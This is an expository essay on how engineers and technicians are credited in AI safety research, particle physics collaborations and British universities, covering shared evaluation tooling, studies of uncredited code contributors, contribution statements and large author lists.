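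In one version of *Research Engineer*, the Institute describes the job as "turning research ideas into working systems." It hires research engineers for particular teams, such as the one studying AI's effects on society. The table shows how software engineers, research engineers and scientists might divide the invented project. It is simplified, since the jobs overlap.

| Job | Usual responsibility | In the invented project |
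|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, central team | Parts that every test shares | Connections to models, sandbox, logs |
| Research engineer, research team | Code for that team's experiments | An agent that can write and run programs, and the 60 runs |
| Research scientist, research team | The task, and what counts as a good answer | The requests, the definition of a false claim, the comparison model |

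The central team is on the same pay scale as the research engineers and scientists, which suggests the Institute doesn't treat it as a lower tier. At the top level, almost half of the salary is a "technical allowance" added to a base of £74,605.

Because the teams share Inspect, they also share its bugs. Suppose the suspicious zero in the invented project came from a fault in Inspect that cut off long requests. After a report, the central team could fix it for everyone at the Institute, whereas ten teams with their own code might each have a different bug to fix. But until someone reported it, every team with long prompts could get wrong results, and a software engineer who never reads the results would be unlikely to notice. The central team therefore relies on reports from the researchers who use the tool. Art O'Cathain, one of its engineers, said that bug reports and requests from people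 running ready-made tests had been very useful in guiding Inspect's development.

### When one tool starts to pay

A central team costs the same no matter how few people use its tool, so it is worth having only if enough people do. The figures in the following example are invented.

If each research team spent six months of an engineer's time a year building and maintaining its own test code, ten teams would spend 60 months. If three engineers instead built one tool for everyone, they would spend 36 months a year, and each team would spend one month a year learning it and adapting its tests. The total for ten teams would be 46 months, a saving of 14. With *n* teams, separate tools would take 6*n* months and the shared tool would take 36 + *n*, so the shared tool would save time with eight or more teams.

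This leaves out the time teams spend waiting. Suppose each team sends the central engineers 12 requests a year, and one of the three engineers works only on these, taking an average of 1.6 working days on each. That engineer can handle 150 requests in a year of 240 working days. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average time from request to fix is 1.6/(1 − ρ) days, where ρ is the share of the engineer's time that requests take up. With ten teams, ρ is 120/150, or 0.8, so a fix takes eight days on average. Assume a team loses a quarter of that time, because its members can usually find something else to do.

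| Teams | Separate tools | Shared tool, no waiting | Shared tool, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | 43 | 47 |
| 8 | 48 | 44 | 49 |
| 9 | 54 | 45 | 53 |
| 10 | 60 | 46 | 58 |
| 11 | 66 | 47 | 69 |
| 12 | 72 | 48 | 120 |

*Engineer-months a year, rounded; all figures are invented.*

Once waiting time is counted, the shared tool is worthwhile only for nine or ten teams. With fewer than nine, there are too few users to justify the fixed effort. With more than ten, the engineer has almost no slack, so one long request delays all those behind it. Good results with ten teams would therefore be a poor guide to results with 12, when a fix takes 40 days on average.

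Hiring another engineer would help, and so would letting teams make some changes themselves. Inspect allows this because anyone can write an extension as a separate package. If 12 teams each handled half of their own requests as quickly as the central engineer would have, the total would fall from 120 months to about 57.

A poor fit can remove the saving even if nobody waits. Suppose three of the ten teams find that the tool doesn't suit their work and write their own code. They have still spent a month each on the shared tool, so the total is 36 + 10 + 18 = 64 months, four more than if every team had worked separately. The result also depends on the six months each team would otherwise spend on its own code. If that were four months, the shared tool would save time only with more than 12 teams, even with no waiting.

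The example also leaves out users outside the organisation. Apollo's savings don't appear in the Institute's budget, but a public body might reasonably count them. Outside users also add requests, although some contribute fixes.

### Requests that wait

Apollo had feared slow replies, but Allaire's team gave good answers within minutes or hours and often added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it. Apollo was a large and desirable user trying out the tool, so smaller users may not have received the same support.

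There is also evidence of delays at Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests that outside contributors write and other people check and maintain. Arcadia Impact, which managed the collection for the Institute in 2025, appealed for money that autumn in a document also titled *Inspect Evals*. It had asked the Institute to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. Users and contributors had called slow responses a significant problem, so it had promised to answer bug reports and proposed changes within three days. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to do so more than 80% of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45.

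Arcadia Impact was asking for funding, so it had reason to stress the shortage. But the testimonials in the same appeal make the service look better than the staffing figures do. One contributor said reviews usually came within 24 hours, and another had five of six proposed changes reviewed within three working days. Neel Nanda and others gave Arcadia Impact the $50,000 it had asked for.

By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintained the Inspect Evals collection, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). It accepted code only from contributors it had approved in advance. Anyone else could report a problem and upload the logs, or keep a test in their own repository and add it to a public register. This should reduce the number of changes the maintainers have to review, but it moves some of the upkeep back to the people who write the tests.

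### How the tool affects the tests

When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes and 78. Both scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and METR suspected that they were sensitive to Vivaria's scaffold, the prompts and other code around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer on Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 on Vivaria.

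These effects are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. When METR ran three of the models on a larger set of tasks, the two tools gave very similar results (116 and 119 minutes for o3). METR also found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that replacing its usual agents with those two commercial ones made little difference for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

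A shared tool could also influence which questions people ask, though this is harder to measure. Researchers can run a test from the collection with one command, so they may choose it over a better one that would take a month to write. A study in which people talk to a model for several weeks doesn't fit easily into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The Institute also does research that doesn't fit this format easily, such as a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in 2025. But a small group without its own engineers might find it harder to go beyond what the tool makes easy.

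Sharing code also makes different evaluators' results less independent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation based its version of Cybench, a cybersecurity test, on the copy in Inspect Evals. If that copy contained an error, the British and American governments could get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation. Users told Arcadia Impact that some tests failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured, and that they ran their own checks because they didn't fully trust the code. Those checks are sensible, but they repeat some of the work that sharing was meant to save.

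Correcting a shared test may also mean that old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. UK AISI's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends rerunning the older models, but this can be expensive and may be impossible. When METR changed its tasks and its tool together, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

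### Engineers whose output is software

A scientist who uses Inspect in a study can publish a paper, but an engineer who spends the same months making its sandboxes more secure may have only the code as a record of the work. The Institute asks users to cite Inspect as the work of "AI Security Institute, UK", so the citations don't name the engineers. The software also has a citable record, *Inspect AI* (2024), with a short white paper. Allaire was well known before he built Inspect and gets public credit as its creator, but most engineers who maintain this kind of tool don't have his reputation.

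Not being named as authors matters less to Inspect's engineers while they stay at the Institute, which pays them on the same scale as its scientists. It could matter more if they applied for research jobs elsewhere, since Google DeepMind, for instance, wants at least one publication from its senior staff scientists. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 15 people who built tools for it as authors, but they built those tools for one project. Inspect's engineers serve so many projects that they could hardly be authors of every paper that uses it.

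Arcadia Impact said that people who write individual tests had too little incentive to check their code and make it reliable enough for high-stakes uses, such as testing a model before its release. A researcher can publish a new test once it works for the paper, and the maintainers then have to make it run for anyone else.

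## Code writers missing from author lists

Inspect's engineers leave a public record of their work even when no paper names them. Most open research code is on GitHub, a website that stores a project's files in a repository and records each change (a commit) under the account of the person who made it. Anyone can compare that record with a paper's author list to see whether the list leaves out people who worked on the code. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) made this comparison on a large scale.

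### Matching papers to their code

Brown and colleagues took their papers from four sources that link papers to repositories. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) and SoftwareX publish papers about software and require authors to share it. The PLOS journals require a statement about where the data and code are. Papers with Code was a website that linked machine learning papers to their code. After dropping papers with several repositories, and repositories with several papers, the researchers had 138,596 paper-repository pairs. About 94% (129,615) came from Papers with Code, so the results are mostly about machine learning and related fields, which makes them a better guide to safety research than a study of science in general would be.

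The researchers then had to match accounts to authors. Jane Doe might use the account "jdoe" or "janedoe123", and only 31% of the accounts in their training sample showed an email address. Two people therefore labelled 2,999 author-account pairs as a match or not, and the researchers trained a small language model on most of them. On the 557 pairs held back for testing, 94% of the matches the model proposed were correct, and it found 95% of the real matches.

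Those combinations all came from JOSS, where the researchers expected an unusually large share of the coders to be authors. They also tested the model on 20 papers from each of the other sources. For Papers with Code, every match it proposed was correct, but it found only 81% of the real ones. Each missed match makes an author who wrote code look like a non-author. The model was more likely to miss people whose names weren't Anglo-Saxon, most often when they used a chosen English name on GitHub and a different name on the paper.

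For most of the analysis, the researchers kept only repositories that contained program code and had no commits more than 90 days after publication. They also required each paper to have at least one citation and 3 to 11 authors. This left 19,900 papers, 88% of them from Papers with Code.

### How many people were left out

The average paper had 4.8 authors, only one of whom had committed code. About 70% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 10% of middle authors and 8% of last authors, who are often the supervisors. The typical paper in the sample therefore looks like the work of a hybrid researcher-engineer with several advisers and helpers, rather than of a scientist and an engineer sharing the project equally.

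Brown and colleagues also found that 5,694 papers, or 28.6%, had at least one code contributor who matched none of the authors. The paper elsewhere gives the count as 6,529 for the same percentage, but 5,694 is the number that fits a sample of 19,900. The share hadn't changed much over time, and larger teams didn't leave out fewer people.

The 28.6% is too high as an estimate of papers with uncredited coders. The researchers checked 200 of the unmatched contributors by hand, looking at their profiles and personal websites. Only 78 (39%) were definitely not authors. Another 61 were probably authors whom the model had missed, and the other 61 had profiles with too little information to tell. If the same proportions applied to papers, between 11% and 20% would have a coder who wasn't an author. This range is rough because the researchers sampled people rather than papers, and one paper can have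 many unmatched contributors.

The error rate on Papers with Code also suggests that some unmatched contributors may be authors the model missed. If the model found one coding author per paper and that was 81% of the real number, it missed about 0.23 per paper. The researchers counted about 0.5 unmatched contributors per paper, so nearly half of them could be authors.

Most of the 78 confirmed outsiders had also done little. Half of them made less than 3% of the commits in their repository, although a quarter made more than about 11%. By contrast, half of the 61 unclear cases owned the repository, and the typical one had made every commit in it. Many were probably the paper's main programmer, and so quite likely an author, using an account name that didn't identify them.

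Commits are also a poor measure of how much someone contributed, since one might correct a spelling mistake and another might add a month's work. If four people write the code and one of them uploads it, the record shows one coder. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that this may hide junior staff in particular, and that some repositories were "code dumps" copied to GitHub just before publication. So their method overcounts unlisted coders in some papers and misses them entirely in others.

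The GitHub record also doesn't show why someone wasn't an author. Someone outside the team may have fixed a bug in the released code. The team may have started from a copy of an older project, whose contributors can then appear in the new project's record. An engineer may have turned down authorship, or a supervisor may have left out a student who deserved it. All four cases can look the same in the repository, though only the last is clearly unfair.

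The study's biggest gap for AI safety is company research. A paper whose code stays inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind has no public repository, so it can't be in the sample. The limit of 11 authors would have excluded *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which had 26, even if Anthropic had published all its code. The 90-day rule also removes any tool that people keep improving, such as Inspect. The study has no evidence on whether uncredited engineering is more or less common in these cases.

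### Citations and careers

Brown and colleagues found that, among papers of the same age with the same number of authors, each additional author who coded was associated with about 4.2% more citations. This association was no longer statistically significant once they also controlled for field, article type and whether the paper was free to read.

The citation gain may not have vanished, though. The researchers let the gain differ between groups of papers when they added each control, so the figure that lost significance describes only one group. In the analysis of free access, that group was paywalled papers, about 5% of the sample. For the free papers, the same analysis implies a gain of about 5%, close to the original figure. Either way, the gain is small, and it doesn't show that adding a programmer earns a paper more citations, because ambitious projects may both need more programmers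 and attract more readers.

The results for careers look more serious. The researchers compared the h-indexes of 53,681 people with at least three papers in the dataset, controlling for how many papers each had published overall. A person's h-index is the largest number *h* such that they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

| How many of their papers they coded for | H-index compared with people who never coded | The same, among people who are usually first author |
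|---|---|---|
| Some, but fewer than half | 27% lower | 15% higher |
| At least half, but not all | 54% lower | No significant difference |
| All | 62% lower | 22% lower |

Brown and colleagues suggest that the scientific reward system may penalise people who write a lot of code. That may be true, but age could explain much of the pattern, because they controlled for the number of papers but not for career length. A second-year PhD student might have written the code for all four of her papers and have an h-index of 3, while her supervisor might have stopped programming 15 years ago and have an h-index of 45. Her h-index would be lower because she has had less time to collect citations, not because she writes code.

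The last column supports this explanation, since people who are usually first author tend to be at a similar, early career stage, and the gap is much smaller among them. Even in that group, people who always code have a lower h-index, and the gap is 46% among people who are usually last author. Following the same people for ten years would help separate the effect of coding from the effect of age, and the researchers recommend such studies.

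### What a contribution statement adds

In most papers, author order is the main clue about who did what, but it doesn't show whether the second author built the training system or rewrote the introduction. Some papers include a contribution statement, usually at the end, that lists what each author did, either in free text or with roles from a standard list.

The most common list of contributor roles is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. Its 14 roles are conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. In 2024, 22.5% of publications with full text in a prominent database used it, or about 850,000 papers, according to earlier work cited in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and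 HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026). The paper adds that contribution statements are still uncommon in data visualization and human–computer interaction (HCI).

Most contribution statements used to be free text, at least in *Nature* and *Science*, the two best-known scientific journals. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scientific Contributions through Citation Context and Division of Labor*, collected 7,408 statements from research articles published in the two journals between 2011 and 2023. Only 863 of them, or 12%, had a structured format.

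Solen and colleagues asked 21 researchers to describe who had done what on a recent paper, first in their own words and then using CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles. The list reminded some of them of work they had forgotten. But it had no obvious place for designing a study, recruiting participants or designing an interface, so several people filed design work under "Software" or "Resources". The participants were one researcher's recent collaborators and people those collaborators passed the survey on to, and at least one person refused to take part because they objected to contribution statements. The survey therefore shows a range of opinions but not how common each one is.

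A contribution statement wouldn't necessarily help the people Brown and colleagues were worried about, because it normally covers only the authors, not programmers left off the author list. Authors also write the statement themselves, and nobody checks it. A reviewer of Solen and colleagues' paper pointed out that readers can trust these statements only as much as they trust the people who wrote them. A statement is more useful to an engineer who is already an author, usually in the middle of the list, and wants a future employer to know what the job involved.

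### What the machine learning conferences require

Most academic machine learning papers appear at conferences, and the author instructions for the three largest don't ask for a contribution statement. NeurIPS (2026) requires the paper, references, appendices and a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility and ethics. Authors must also choose a "contribution type", but this describes the paper (for example, as mainly theory), not the people. In its template on Overleaf, a website for writing papers, NeurIPS tells authors to put the lead author first. ICML's 2026 instructions describe the format of the paper and its supplementary material but don't mention individual contributions. For papers submitted in September 2026, ICLR recommends statements on ethics and reproducibility and requires one on the use of AI.

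ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists common research subtasks to help authors report what they used a language model for. When ICLR explained its 2026 rules, it quoted its code of ethics, under which authors must acknowledge all contributions to the research and contributors should expect to "receive credit for their work". Yet ICLR has no similar list for people's contributions. Six coauthors may therefore have to disclose that a language model wrote their plotting code, but not which of them wrote the training code.

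Anonymous review partly explains why there is no such requirement. Reviewers at these conferences aren't supposed to know who the authors are, so a statement with names could go only into the final version. That is easy to arrange, since ICLR already leaves acknowledgements out of the page limit. Authors can also add a statement voluntarily. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) ends with a table of the CRediT roles of all 11 authors, some of whom come from a training programme for safety researchers.

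The conferences' deadlines probably affect engineers more than the missing statement does. NeurIPS and ICLR both fix the set of authors at the abstract deadline. For ICLR that was 11 September 2026, and the reviews come out on 29 October. If the reviewers of a safety paper ask for the same experiment on a larger model, and the team borrows an engineer for two weeks to get it running, the team can't make her an author, even if the new result gets the paper accepted. It can thank her in the acknowledgements, but those don't count towards an h-index.

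### One statement written two ways

Suppose five people write the paper on the model that falsely claims to have tested its code. A free-text statement might read:

> Okafor proposed the question, designed the comparison models and wrote most of the paper. Rao wrote the training code, ran the 60 safety-training runs and found that the evaluation script was cutting off long requests. Novak built the sandbox and the log of programs the model ran. Kaya wrote and checked the coding requests, read 1,200 of the model's answers and wrote the script that counts false claims. Lindqvist supervised the project, obtained the computing budget and edited the paper.

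The same work in CRediT would look like this:

| Author | CRediT roles |
|---|---|
| Okafor | Conceptualization, methodology, writing (original draft) |
| Rao | Software, investigation, validation |
| Novak | Software |
| Kaya | Data curation, investigation, software |
| Lindqvist | Supervision, funding acquisition, writing (review and editing) |

The table is quicker to read, and a computer could easily total the roles across thousands of papers. But it lists three of the five people under "Software", which CRediT defines broadly enough to include writing programs, implementing code and testing existing code. Rao did research engineering, including the discovery that saved the paper from a false result. Novak's work was closer to ordinary software engineering, and other projects could reuse it. Kaya's script may have been only 200 lines long, but to write it she had to decide what counts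 as a false claim, a scientific decision that the paper's main number depends on.

CRediT's standard contributor roles can hide differences between contributions. *Attention Is All You Need*, the Transformer paper, describes each person's work in a footnote. Under CRediT, Niki Parmar's many model variants and the library that sped up the whole team's research would both have been listed as "Software". *Scaling Monosemanticity* names the person who proposed the regular baselines, which no CRediT role would show.

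Some research groups add levels to the roles. Willett's lab at the University of Calgary marks each contribution as high or low and allows notes beside it. The notes would help here, but the levels might make things worse. If the team judged them by hours of work, Novak's software contribution would be high and Kaya's low, although an error in Kaya's script would do more damage to the conclusion. The GitHub record can also misrepresent contributions. If Rao uploaded the finished code, a study like Brown and colleagues' would count only one of the paper's three coders.

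A short free-text statement probably suits a small safety team better than CRediT, which makes more sense for a journal or funder comparing thousands of papers. A team can still use CRediT's 14 roles as a checklist before writing its statement. Solen and colleagues recommend something similar for their fields. They want conferences to encourage statements, exempt them from page limits and offer examples, without requiring statements or a single format.

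### Agreeing on authorship at the start

A statement written in the last week of a project can't settle much, because by then people have forgotten some of the work and formed firm views about their place in the list. Suppose that Novak, in the invented team, belongs to a central software group and joins the project for three weeks in March, and the team submits the paper in September. Okafor may think of the sandbox as a service, like the computing cluster, and not consider Novak an author. Novak may think the main result depends on his log. Both views are reasonable, and neither person has had a reason to mention theirs.

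The team could have avoided this with a 20-minute conversation in the first week. They could have agreed that anyone whose code or data produced a number in the paper would be an author, and that people who made smaller fixes would be acknowledged. Under that rule, Novak would be an author, but a colleague who spent an afternoon repairing a library would not. They could also have agreed that Okafor would be first author and Rao second, unless the balance of the work changed. Rao would then have known what credit to expect before she spent two months on training runs, and could have asked for something different while the others still needed her help.

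Solen and colleagues' survey gives some support for this. One participant had written down their contributions to argue for first place. Another had been too frightened to discuss authorship with their supervisors, published the paper alone and now regretted it. Solen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which CRediT helped resolve disputes, particularly between junior and senior authors. But a written list doesn't change who is in charge, and one participant observed that advisers have the final say. Others may feel obliged to overstate a supervisor's contribution. None of this evidence compares teams that agreed on authorship early with teams that didn't, so the idea that early agreement prevents disputes is plausible but unproven.

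Authorship plans also change. Willett was one of the 21 survey respondents and became an author only after the other two had finished analysing the survey. A team therefore needs to review its authorship agreement at least once, and for a conference paper it has to do so before the abstract deadline, while it can still add a name.

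## Papers with thousands of authors: AI model reports and particle physics

Training a leading language model or running a particle detector can take thousands of people, and the order of names on a paper can't show what each of them did. AI companies and particle physicists have handled this problem differently, and the differences matter a great deal to engineers.

### Two AI model reports

AI companies often publish a report on a new model's abilities and how they tested it. OpenAI asked readers to cite its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as "OpenAI (2023)", so nobody is first author. At the end, the report sorts contributors into six areas: pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), long context (handling long documents), vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation, and deployment. For each area, it lists the core contributors and their roles, then the people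 who worked on particular tasks. Each list is alphabetical, and one person can appear in several.

This format is good for engineers. By a rough count, ten of the 18 core contributors to pretraining led work on computers or software infrastructure, in roles such as "Hardware correctness lead" and "Uptime and stability lead". Another list, "Training run babysitting", has 24 names, presumably people who watched the run for crashes and other faults. They include Greg Brockman, the co-founder, and Jakub Pachocki, the overall lead for pretraining. Under CRediT, this work would probably have counted as "Investigation" or "Software".

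The vision team had a research lead, Hyeonwoo Noh, and an engineering lead, Raul Puri. But both also appear in the lists for architecture research, distributed training infrastructure and babysitting. An outsider can therefore see that OpenAI recognised two kinds of leadership and that the two leads shared much of the work, which a single job title would not show.

The lists have limits, though. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Readers can find out who led data sourcing but not what the data contained, so they can't judge how hard the job was or how well that person did it. Someone who helped for a week may also appear beside someone who spent a year on the same task. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) still sorted people by area and listed seven people who did legal work.

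Google gave far less detail in Comanici, Bieber and colleagues' *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It wrote that "over 3000 individuals" had worked on Gemini, including researchers, engineers and operations staff, and listed the contributors without roles. The 2017 Transformer paper described Noam Shazeer's part in inventing the architecture in detail, but *Gemini 2.5* gives only his name. The only person whose work Google described in the credits was Joel Zhang, an independent developer who had set up Gemini to play Pokémon.

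Google also said that the order of the names was random. But the initials of the first 43 given names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", so somebody arranged at least the beginning. Researchers usually cite a paper by its first author, and Gheorghe Comanici is apparently listed first because the message starts with a G.

An employer can learn from the contributor list that someone worked on something connected with Gemini, but that is probably on their CV already. It is easier to see what each person did in a paper with fewer authors. Mary Phuong is one of the thousands of Gemini contributors, but she is also first author of two papers on dangerous capabilities that the Gemini team cited, one with only nine authors. Engineers whose work went only into the model have no such papers.

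### How CMS decides who can sign

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. CMS and ATLAS are two of the detectors that record the collisions, and each shares its name with the collaboration of universities and laboratories that built it. A single measurement may depend on people who built a component 15 years earlier, wrote the software that interprets its signals or worked night shifts in the control room. According to Wissenschaftliche Integrität, a German website on research integrity, such collaborations usually list all their members as authors because every kind of contribution is essential, whether someone analysed data or calibrated a detector.

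Not every member of the ATLAS particle physics collaboration is an author of its papers. *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025), a paper on the software that tracks who has qualified for authorship, reports that ATLAS has over 6,000 active members, of whom just over 2,500 are authors. The rest may still be qualifying, or may do work that doesn't lead to authorship.

According to CMS's *Paper Tool Management Website*, a new member automatically becomes an author after spending at least a year in the collaboration and doing six months of service work, or four months if they registered after 1 July 2025. For physicists and engineers, CMS must also have received a payment towards the detector's running costs. The leader of the member's institutional team can prevent them from becoming an author.

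Service work is work that the whole experiment needs. CMS (2015) describes it in its constitution as covering technical work and shifts. Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* gives examples from the other detector, such as writing software to check reconstructed particle jets, making computer-aided design files and improving a control system. Before signing any physics paper, a physicist therefore has to do some of the work that a safety team might leave to its engineers.

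The more authors an institution has, the more money and service work it owes, although doctoral students don't add to either. In slides for new members, CMS (2015) linked the author list to running costs of about 15 million Swiss francs a year. These obligations probably discourage team leaders from adding a colleague as a favour, whereas an AI company can add a name to a model report for free.

CMS papers group authors by institution and list them alphabetically within each one. People can decline to sign a particular paper, and a committee can add an outsider who made a significant contribution to one. Authors who leave can normally keep signing for a year. Those who retire or leave the field get another four months for each year they were signing members before 2010, the year CMS gives for its first physics paper, up to four years. Someone who joined in 2000 and retired in 2016 could sign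 for 12 months plus another 40. The extension gives people who spent a decade building the detector, before there were results to publish, some credit for the results that came later.

### Engineers, technicians and outside programmers

Engineers can sign CMS physics papers on the same conditions as physicists, and the collaboration's database has separate categories for electronics, mechanical and software engineers. CMS puts technicians in another category, and its general rule for authorship mentions only physicists, doctoral students and engineers, so a technician who spent years assembling the detector would normally need the committee to make an exception. CMS says that in principle everyone who has contributed has the right to sign, but only within these rules.

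Two software engineers could write similar code for the CMS detector, but only one might be an author, because authorship also depends on their employer. Some institutions provide CMS with specialist computing or engineering but take no part in analysing the physics. They don't normally pay running costs, and their staff don't normally sign physics papers.

Even author lists with thousands of names leave out some of the people who wrote the code. Physicists compare their data with simulated collisions, and much of the simulation software comes from people outside the experiments. ATLAS may discuss unpublished results with these programmers, but that doesn't make them authors of its papers. If they contribute significantly, ATLAS may thank them or let them sign a public note. They are in much the same position as the engineers who maintain Inspect at the AI Security Institute.

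### What counts when everyone is an author

A physicist can't avoid the long author list by writing a five-author paper on new data, because CMS allows papers with short author lists to use only information it has already published. People who want to know who did an analysis therefore look at its internal notes. CMS told new members in 2015 that these notes had no authorship rules "other than common sense", so a note can list just the people who did the work, and colleagues at other universities can read it.

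People also get credit for the roles they hold. Each CMS physics group normally has two conveners, who coordinate its work for two years and have primary responsibility for its results. The coordinators above them choose the conveners after consulting a search committee, and the collaboration's board must approve the choice.

Conference talks are another form of recognition, because one person presents the work of thousands. CMS members recommend speakers, including themselves, and a committee chooses among them based on their expertise, past talks, need for exposure and service work. ATLAS (2020) ranked candidates by their contributions to the experiment and called the allocation of talks a "recognition tool". Reference letters probably provide much of the remaining recognition, since a convener can explain that an applicant found the error that had held up an analysis for months.

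This system depends on the judgement of senior people, who may overlook someone. ATLAS admitted in 2020 that it had to make appointments to roles such as convener more transparent. ATLAS says it had already set up a task force on recognition in 2013–14 and done a follow-up study in 2018. It still considered alphabetical lists "a great strength". That seems reasonable, because arguing about the order of 2,500 names would take a lot of time and produce very little information.

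Staff at AI companies can likewise build a reputation through internal documents, promotions and leading projects, but outsiders see only what the company publishes. OpenAI's list of GPT-4 roles was unusually helpful because it made public the sort of information that CMS keeps mostly in its internal records.

### Does a name on a long list mean anything?

The strongest critics of long author lists say the lists reward people for taking part. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (Khan and Tozal, 2025) compares the Google Scholar profiles of Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize in physics, and a present-day research software engineer without a doctorate. Feynman had 157 publications and an h-index of 62. The engineer had 1,775 publications and an h-index of 239, which Khan and Tozal attribute to work in large experimental collaborations. They think CERN's practice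 distorts the measures universities use to judge people, though they don't call it abuse.

Khan and Tozal are right that nobody should compare these two people by counting papers, but this is a weak argument for leaving the engineer off the papers. They treat software as support for science, but a fault in the software that reconstructs collisions could invalidate hundreds of results. They also write that CERN papers credit all CERN members, which the CMS rules and the ATLAS figures contradict.

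They divide credit by position in the author list. The first two authors get one point each, the third a half, the fourth a third, the fifth a fifth and the sixth an eighth. The denominators follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The total never exceeds about 3.36 points, however long the list. This might work for a team of five that lists people by contribution, as Khan and Tozal recommend. With 3,000 authors, the first six would get about 94% of the credit. For Gemini 2.5, the formula would give Comanici and Eric Bieber one point each because their first names begin with G and E, the first two letters of "Gemini".

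The physics lists do at least guarantee a minimum contribution to the experiment. A new author on a CMS paper has normally spent a year in the collaboration and done several months of service work, though they may not have worked on that particular result or even read the paper. Google gave no such threshold for its Gemini list, so a person named there could have spent three years on the training system or a few weeks helping with a launch.

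For an engineer, being on a long author list is still better than being left off, as when a paper lists eight scientists and thanks "the infrastructure team". The long list lets the engineer prove involvement, but the next employer will need other evidence of what the engineer did and how well.

### Rules that AI organisations could copy

A company or safety institute could easily copy CMS's published authorship threshold and apply it equally to engineers and scientists. Novak, the invented engineer who built the sandbox for the study of false claims, would then have known from the start whether he would be an author. But the rule should make engineers authors only on papers that depend substantially on their work. If an institute published 30 papers a year and its central engineers signed all of them, Novak would have 90 papers after three years, while Okafor, who led the study, might have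 six. Employers would soon ignore Novak's papers.

Separate technical papers would avoid this problem. People who sign a primarily technical CMS paper don't have to meet the authorship conditions for physics papers, so a detector's builders can publish an account of it under their own names. The AI Security Institute could publish a similar paper on Inspect every year or two, signed by the engineers who had worked on the tool since the previous paper.

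The rule for people who leave would suit AI companies. An engineer who builds the training code for a safety study and moves to a competitor two months before publication has done the same work as one who stays. The right to decline to sign could also be useful for safety reports. An evaluator who thought a company's conclusion from the tests was too reassuring could withdraw their name, though managers would know who had done so. Companies could treat outside testers as ATLAS treats some non-members, who can work with its authors on a specific topic and sign the resulting papers without the usual financial and service commitments.

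Other physics rules depend on open collaboration. CMS is a consortium of academic institutions whose funding agencies sign agreements to share the work of building and running the detector. Its charge for each author works because separate institutions each have to pay their share. In a single company, one department would only be paying another. CMS members also elect their leaders through a board where the institutions vote, so they have some say in who gets career-making roles. Staff at an AI company usually have no say in this.

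The most important difference between the two fields is probably who the next employer is. A CMS physicist often applies to another university in the collaboration, where people have read the internal notes, heard the talks and worked with the applicant's convener, so they don't need the author list to know who did what. An AI engineer often applies to a competitor, which can't read the company's internal documents. If AI companies adopted the long alphabetical list without sharing such records, the engineer would be worse off than the physicist.

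AI organisations would do better to copy OpenAI's 2023 lists, which give roles and tasks beside the names. A company may be reluctant because listing someone as "Throughput lead" shows rival recruiters whom to approach. The AI Security Institute has less reason to worry, at least about Inspect, because anyone can already look up who wrote its code.

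## British universities: technicians and research software engineers

Engineers can be authors of CMS's physics papers, but technicians, the laboratory staff who run, build or maintain research equipment, normally need an exception. Laboratories were leaving technicians off papers long before particle physics existed. Since about 2010, people in British universities have been trying to improve the standing of technicians and people who write research software. Their results are a guide to which remedies might help engineers on safety teams.

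### Who worked Robert Boyle's air pump

The seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle published many experiments under his own name, but Shapin (1989) argued in *The Invisible Technician* that paid assistants did much of the work. They tended the furnaces, worked the air pump, and took and recorded readings, sometimes while Boyle was out of the room. Boyle rarely named them in his books, and mentioned them mostly when something went wrong, such as a vessel bursting or the pump leaking.

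Shapin, a historian of science, traced this to ideas about whose word people could trust. Boyle was the son of an earl, and his contemporaries assumed that a gentleman with his own income had little reason to lie. An assistant depended on his master for wages, so they trusted his testimony less. A report was more credible coming from Boyle, even if the assistant had made the observation.

Robert Hooke, who got Robert Boyle's air pump to work, is famous mainly for what he did after he left Boyle's employment. Denis Papin, a French physician who joined Boyle in the 1670s, brought a pump of his own design, ran many of the trials and drafted much of the account. Boyle admitted in print that a few of the conclusions owed more to Papin than to himself, but the book still came out under Boyle's name.

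### What technicians knew that scientists didn't

Three centuries later, Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky, who study how people work, observed technicians in American biology laboratories. Their paper, *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), describes how technicians use instruments to turn cells and chemicals into data, such as counts, images and measurements, which scientists then reason about.

The scientists generally knew more theory, but the technicians knew what a healthy culture looked like, which steps of a procedure could be shortened, and how a particular machine behaved when it wasn't working well. Little of this was in the written protocols, and people learned it mostly by doing the work alongside someone who already knew how. A scientist might therefore be unable to carry out an experiment they had designed.

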